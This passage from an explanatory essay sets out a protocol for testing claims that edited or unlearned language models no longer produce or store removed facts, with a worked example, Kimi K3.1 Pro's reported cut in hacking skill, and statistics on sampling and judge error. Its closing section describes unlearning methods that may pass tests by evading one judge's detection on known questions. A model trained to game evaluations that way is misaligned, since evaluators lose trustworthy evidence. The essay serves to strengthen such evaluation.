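1. State the claim. The developer may claim that the model will not say something, or that it does not store it. A model can meet the first claim and fail the second, as ROME and MEMIT edits did when removing a small part of the edited weights brought back most of the old facts. The developer should also state who has access to the model and what leak rate would refute the claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run a test.
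2. Name the reference. For unlearning, this is a retrained model or a stated proxy. For a knowledge edit it is a target probability, and for steering a target rate. Zero is rarely the right target, since even the retrained TOFU model gave the correct answer in about 17% of single draws. If the retrained model would itself be too dangerous, the developer needs an absolute limit instead.
3. Fix the prompts, paraphrases, decoding settings and query budget. One paraphrase raised a model's probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45, and a top-p of 0.2 hid leaks that appeared at a top-p of 1. The prompts should include questions that depend on the old fact and contexts that tend to bring it back. The evaluator should test the version that users will get, including any quantisation.
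4. Measure the residual probability of the whole answer. The exact probability of the known wordings gives a minimum, and sampled answers give an upper confidence bound. The evaluator then subtracts the reference's rate to get the excess. Greedy decoding can't replace this step, because it missed frequent leaks in the Harry Potter test by Scholten and colleagues.
5. Report the worst prompts as well as the mean. On TOFU, a nearly unchanged average hid new leaks on questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding. The evaluator picks out the worst prompt after seeing the results, so its bound has to hold for all the prompts at once.
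6. Measure how far answers to unrelated prompts have shifted, then grade a sample of the changed answers, because some changes are only rewording. This step catches methods that suppress too much. In the TOFU results of Reisizadeh and colleagues, a method called PMC had a leak@128 of only 0.149, but the model's score on the retain set fell from 0.369 to 0.235.
7. If the claim is about storage, test the weights. The evaluator can quantise the model, retrain it on related facts and read its activations, comparing each result with the reference where possible. Retraining on some unlearned facts brought back 88% of the original accuracy on others.
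8. Give the top-token score last and label it as a summary. It describes a product that decodes greedily, and some top-token metrics are good at detecting stored knowledge, but it can't establish a leak rate.

### A report on Models A and B

In the Eiffel Tower example, both models give Rome a probability of 0.55. Model A gives Paris 0.40 and Model B gives it 0.001. The reference is a target distribution with 0.90 on Rome and 0.001 on Paris. Suppose the developer makes two claims about what each model will say:

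- On every prompt, the model answers "Paris" at most one percentage point more often than the reference.
- Someone who sends the model 1,000 queries has at most a 5% chance of seeing "Paris".

The evaluator uses a fixed set of 20 prompts and draws 200 answers to each by plain sampling. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example counts only "Paris" as a leak and assumes that 19 of the prompts produce the probabilities above. The twentieth prompt raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The counts in the table are close to the averages these probabilities would produce, and the figures for unrelated prompts are invented.

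| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris", original prompt | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1% |
| "Paris" in 200 draws, original prompt | – | 80 | 0 |
| Upper bound, original prompt | – | 50% | 3.0% |
| Mean probability over 20 prompts | 0.1% | 42% | 0.13% |
| "Paris" in all 4,000 draws | – | 1,686 | 5 |
| Upper bound on the mean | – | 43% | 0.26% |
| Mean excess over the reference | – | 42 points | 0.03 points |
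| Probability of "Paris", worst prompt | 0.1% | 83% | 0.73% |
| Upper bound, worst prompt | – | 90% | 4.0% |
| Chance of "Paris" in 1,000 queries, original prompt | 63% | above 99.99% | 63% |
| Chance of "Paris" in 1,000 queries, worst prompt | 63% | above 99.99% | 99.9% |
| $\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ and $\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$, original prompt | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 2.09 | 0.29 and 0.41 |
| Same top token on unrelated prompts | – | 97% | 95% |
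| Summary only: prompts with "Rome" as top token | – | 95% | 100% |

The bounds for single prompts hold for all 20 at once with 95% confidence. The bound on the mean pools the 4,000 draws.

Model A fails both claims by a wide margin, and a handful of draws would have been enough to show it.

Model B meets the first claim, because its largest excess over the reference, on the worst prompt, is 0.63 percentage points. It fails the second. Limiting the chance of a leak over 1,000 queries to 5% allows a leak probability of only $1 - 0.95^{1/1000}$, or about 0.005%, per query, and Model B's is twenty times that even on the original prompt. The reference fails the second claim too, but that wouldn't matter for a corrected fact, where matching the reference is enough. If "Paris" were a password, the developer would have to lower its probability far below the reference's.

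An evaluator who received only text would also reject the second claim, since a model at the claim's limit would produce "Paris" about 0.2 times in 4,000 draws, not five. But they couldn't settle the first claim, because the worst prompt's bound of 4.0% is above the 1.1% that the claim permits. They also couldn't identify the worst prompt from counts this small, because several prompts would probably have one leak each.

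The edit in Model B is still weak. The model gives Rome a probability of 55%, compared with 90% in the reference, so nearly half of its sampled answers name somewhere else. The top-token scores of 95% and 100% don't show this weakness, and they make Model A look almost as good as Model B.

Both verdicts apply only to the 20 prompts.

### Reporting practice in 2026

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a removal claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found this extra training also made the model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

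The company measured the effect on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must make the program run code the attacker chose. Within three attempts, a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

Publishing both figures is better than publishing only the second, and counting success within three attempts is a form of repeated sampling. But the result depends heavily on which model is used as the reference. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model. This is true compared with the unreleased version. However, the previous public model, Kimi K3, scored 33% (Constantin, 2026,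 *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the release gave the public a much more capable model.

The number of tasks also matters, and Maier doesn't give it. The two percentages could come from solving 19 and 17 of 21 tasks, or 181 and 162 of 200. If we treat the two runs as independent, the difference is less than one standard error in the first case and about 2.7 standard errors in the second. Reporting the counts or a confidence interval would show which case is closer to the actual one.

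Moonshot changed the training data rather than editing a finished model, so the released version resembles the retrained model that unlearning research uses as a reference, although earlier training may have included similar material. Much of the skill evidently survives without the removed data. An unlearning method that matched this reference perfectly would still leave a model that solved four-fifths of the tasks, so the reference alone is too weak a standard here.

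Government testers have published results from repeated runs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the British and American AI testing institutes ran in July 2026, including a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the strongest earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. In earlier tests, one of the two most capable closed models completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven.

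These tests measured capability, not removal, but they show why reporting counts is useful. A reader can calculate 95% intervals of 26% to 88% for six successes in ten attempts and 35% to 93% for seven, so the two models may well be equally capable. If an edited model failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Official guidance increasingly recommends reporting this kind of information. In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a draft, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs to argue that accuracy alone is not enough. A second NIST publication, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox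 with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

The second publication tests a statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method, as NIST describes it, separates different sources of variation in the scores and estimates how difficult each question is. An evaluator could adapt it to leaks. If $p_i$ is the leak probability on prompt $i$, a simple version is

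$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ sets the typical leak rate and $\sigma$ measures how much prompts differ. A large $\sigma$ is a warning that a low average conceals some very leaky prompts.

The guidance leaves gaps for anyone checking a removal claim. The International Network's guide mostly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a leak rate measures the latter. NIST still lists how to identify, quantify and communicate uncertainty among its open questions.

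Some public records still report scores without confidence bounds. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2. A scanner tested whether the model would reveal its training data in the text it reproduced. The model passed all 30 trials and received a score of 100.0. If the 30 trials were a random sample of such prompts, the leak rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

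### The cost of sampling

Few benchmark studies try to quantify uncertainty, and Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, attribute this partly to the time and cost of repeated experiments. They also note that some models vary their answers even at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed, so even a single greedy run isn't perfectly repeatable.

For removal claims, the cost depends on whether the evaluator wants to refute the claim or support it. Refuting a false claim is often cheap, as with Model A. Supporting a true one takes many more draws. Suppose the developer claims that the chance of a leak over $K$ queries is at most $\delta$, and the evaluator wants confidence $1-\alpha$. With no leaks at all, the number of draws on a prompt must be at least

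$$n = K\,\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\delta)\right)}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this comes to about 58 clean draws per query in the budget. A budget of 1,000 queries needs about 58,000 draws, and a budget of a million needs about 58 million, which is impractical for most models.

The evaluator can save effort by first computing the exact probabilities of known wordings. If one of them exceeds the limit, the claim is false and no sampling is needed. If none does, importance sampling can provide an estimate, though not a bound, with far fewer draws.

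Reisizadeh and colleagues, who consider 200 draws per question enough for stable estimates of leak@k, also fit a curve to the results:

$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L_k$ is the leak@k score, and a smaller $\gamma$ means that leakage grows more slowly with repeated queries. On TOFU, $\gamma$ is 0.223 for NPO and 0.155 for the retrained model. The curve gives 0.73 for NPO at 128 draws, close to the measured 0.745. Extended to 1,000 draws, it gives 0.83 for NPO and 0.72 for the retrained model. Comparing two models this way at a realistic number of queries takes little compute, but 1,000 draws is well beyond the data, and an average over 400 questions can't support a claim about one dangerous answer.

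### Hidden probabilities and reasoning

When a provider returns only text, an outside evaluator can still sample answers and calculate upper bounds. The provider has the exact probabilities and could publish them, or give them to a regulator in confidence.

A harder problem is that outsiders test a whole service, which may include filters that block some answers. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 in two configurations. One used Moonshot's own service with reasoning and the provider's filter on. The other used the official 4-bit weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed so much between the two that Agarwal considered single summary scores too unstable for policy use. Because the configurations differ in several ways, the audit can't isolate the filter's effect. A clean result with a filter on supports a claim only about the service, because anyone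 who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

Models that reason before answering complicate the measurement further. The probability of the old answer then depends on the reasoning $r$ that comes first:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model recalls the old fact in 5% of its reasoning texts. It gives the old answer 90% of the time after those texts and never after the others, so the leak probability is 4.5%. An evaluator who generated only one reasoning text and measured the probability of the old answer after it would usually get zero and occasionally get 90%.

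An evaluator can fix this by generating many reasoning texts and averaging the probability of the old answer after each. For the same number of texts, this average is never more variable than the fraction of sampled answers that leak. If the provider hides the probabilities, the evaluator has to count leaked answers instead. If users can read the reasoning, the old answer appearing there is also a leak, which raises the rate in this example to at least 5%.

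### Errors by the judge

Sampling requires someone or something to decide which answers leak. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the leaks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless answers, it flags

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

of all answers, where $p$ is the true leak rate. A judge with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$ would flag 1.1% of Model B's answers to the original prompt. The true rate is 0.1%, so most of the flagged answers would be harmless.

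When leaks are rare, people can read every flagged answer and throw out the false alarms. Accounting for missed leaks takes more work, because the evaluator has to estimate the catch rate $s$ from answers that people have labelled and then divide the upper bound by $s$. With a catch rate of 90%, Model B's bound on the original prompt rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. The International Network's guide also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

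On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the answers with a small classifier and with GPT-4o-mini, and both sets of scores showed very similar patterns of leakage. This agreement makes an error specific to one judge less likely, but both judges could miss the same kinds of answer.

### The choice of limits

The developer has to decide whether a 5% chance of a leak is acceptable, based on the harm a leak would do and the number of people who might try to cause one. Statistics can't determine what is acceptable, but they can convert the developer's decision into a limit per query, such as 0.005% for a 5% chance over 1,000 queries. Critics can dispute a tolerance stated this way more easily than an unexplained target for a benchmark score.

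A model with a leak rate just above the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, so the report should include the counts and bounds to let readers with a different tolerance judge for themselves. For example, a reader who accepts a mean leak rate of 0.5% would be satisfied with Model B's five leaks in 4,000 draws.

### Methods tuned to the test

Developers can optimise for any published protocol. RULE, the unlearning method that trains on its own leaked answers, used the same TOFU questions for training and testing. Its low leakage could mean that the model has thoroughly forgotten the material, or that it has learned to avoid answers that one judge detects as leaks on those questions.

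To tell these apart, an independent evaluator can write new prompts after the developer has finished training, keep them private, and use a judge that was not used in the training. The International Network also recommends keeping test questions private. The developer should disclose how many versions of the edit it tried, because the best of fifty attempts may have passed partly by luck.

Using several measurements makes some shortcuts harder to use. A model that outputs gibberish fails the tests for the new answer and for unrelated prompts, and relearning can expose an answer hidden behind a refusal. A developer could still train against all of these tests at once, so the evaluator needs to replace the prompts and the judge from time to time, even though this makes results from different years harder to compare.
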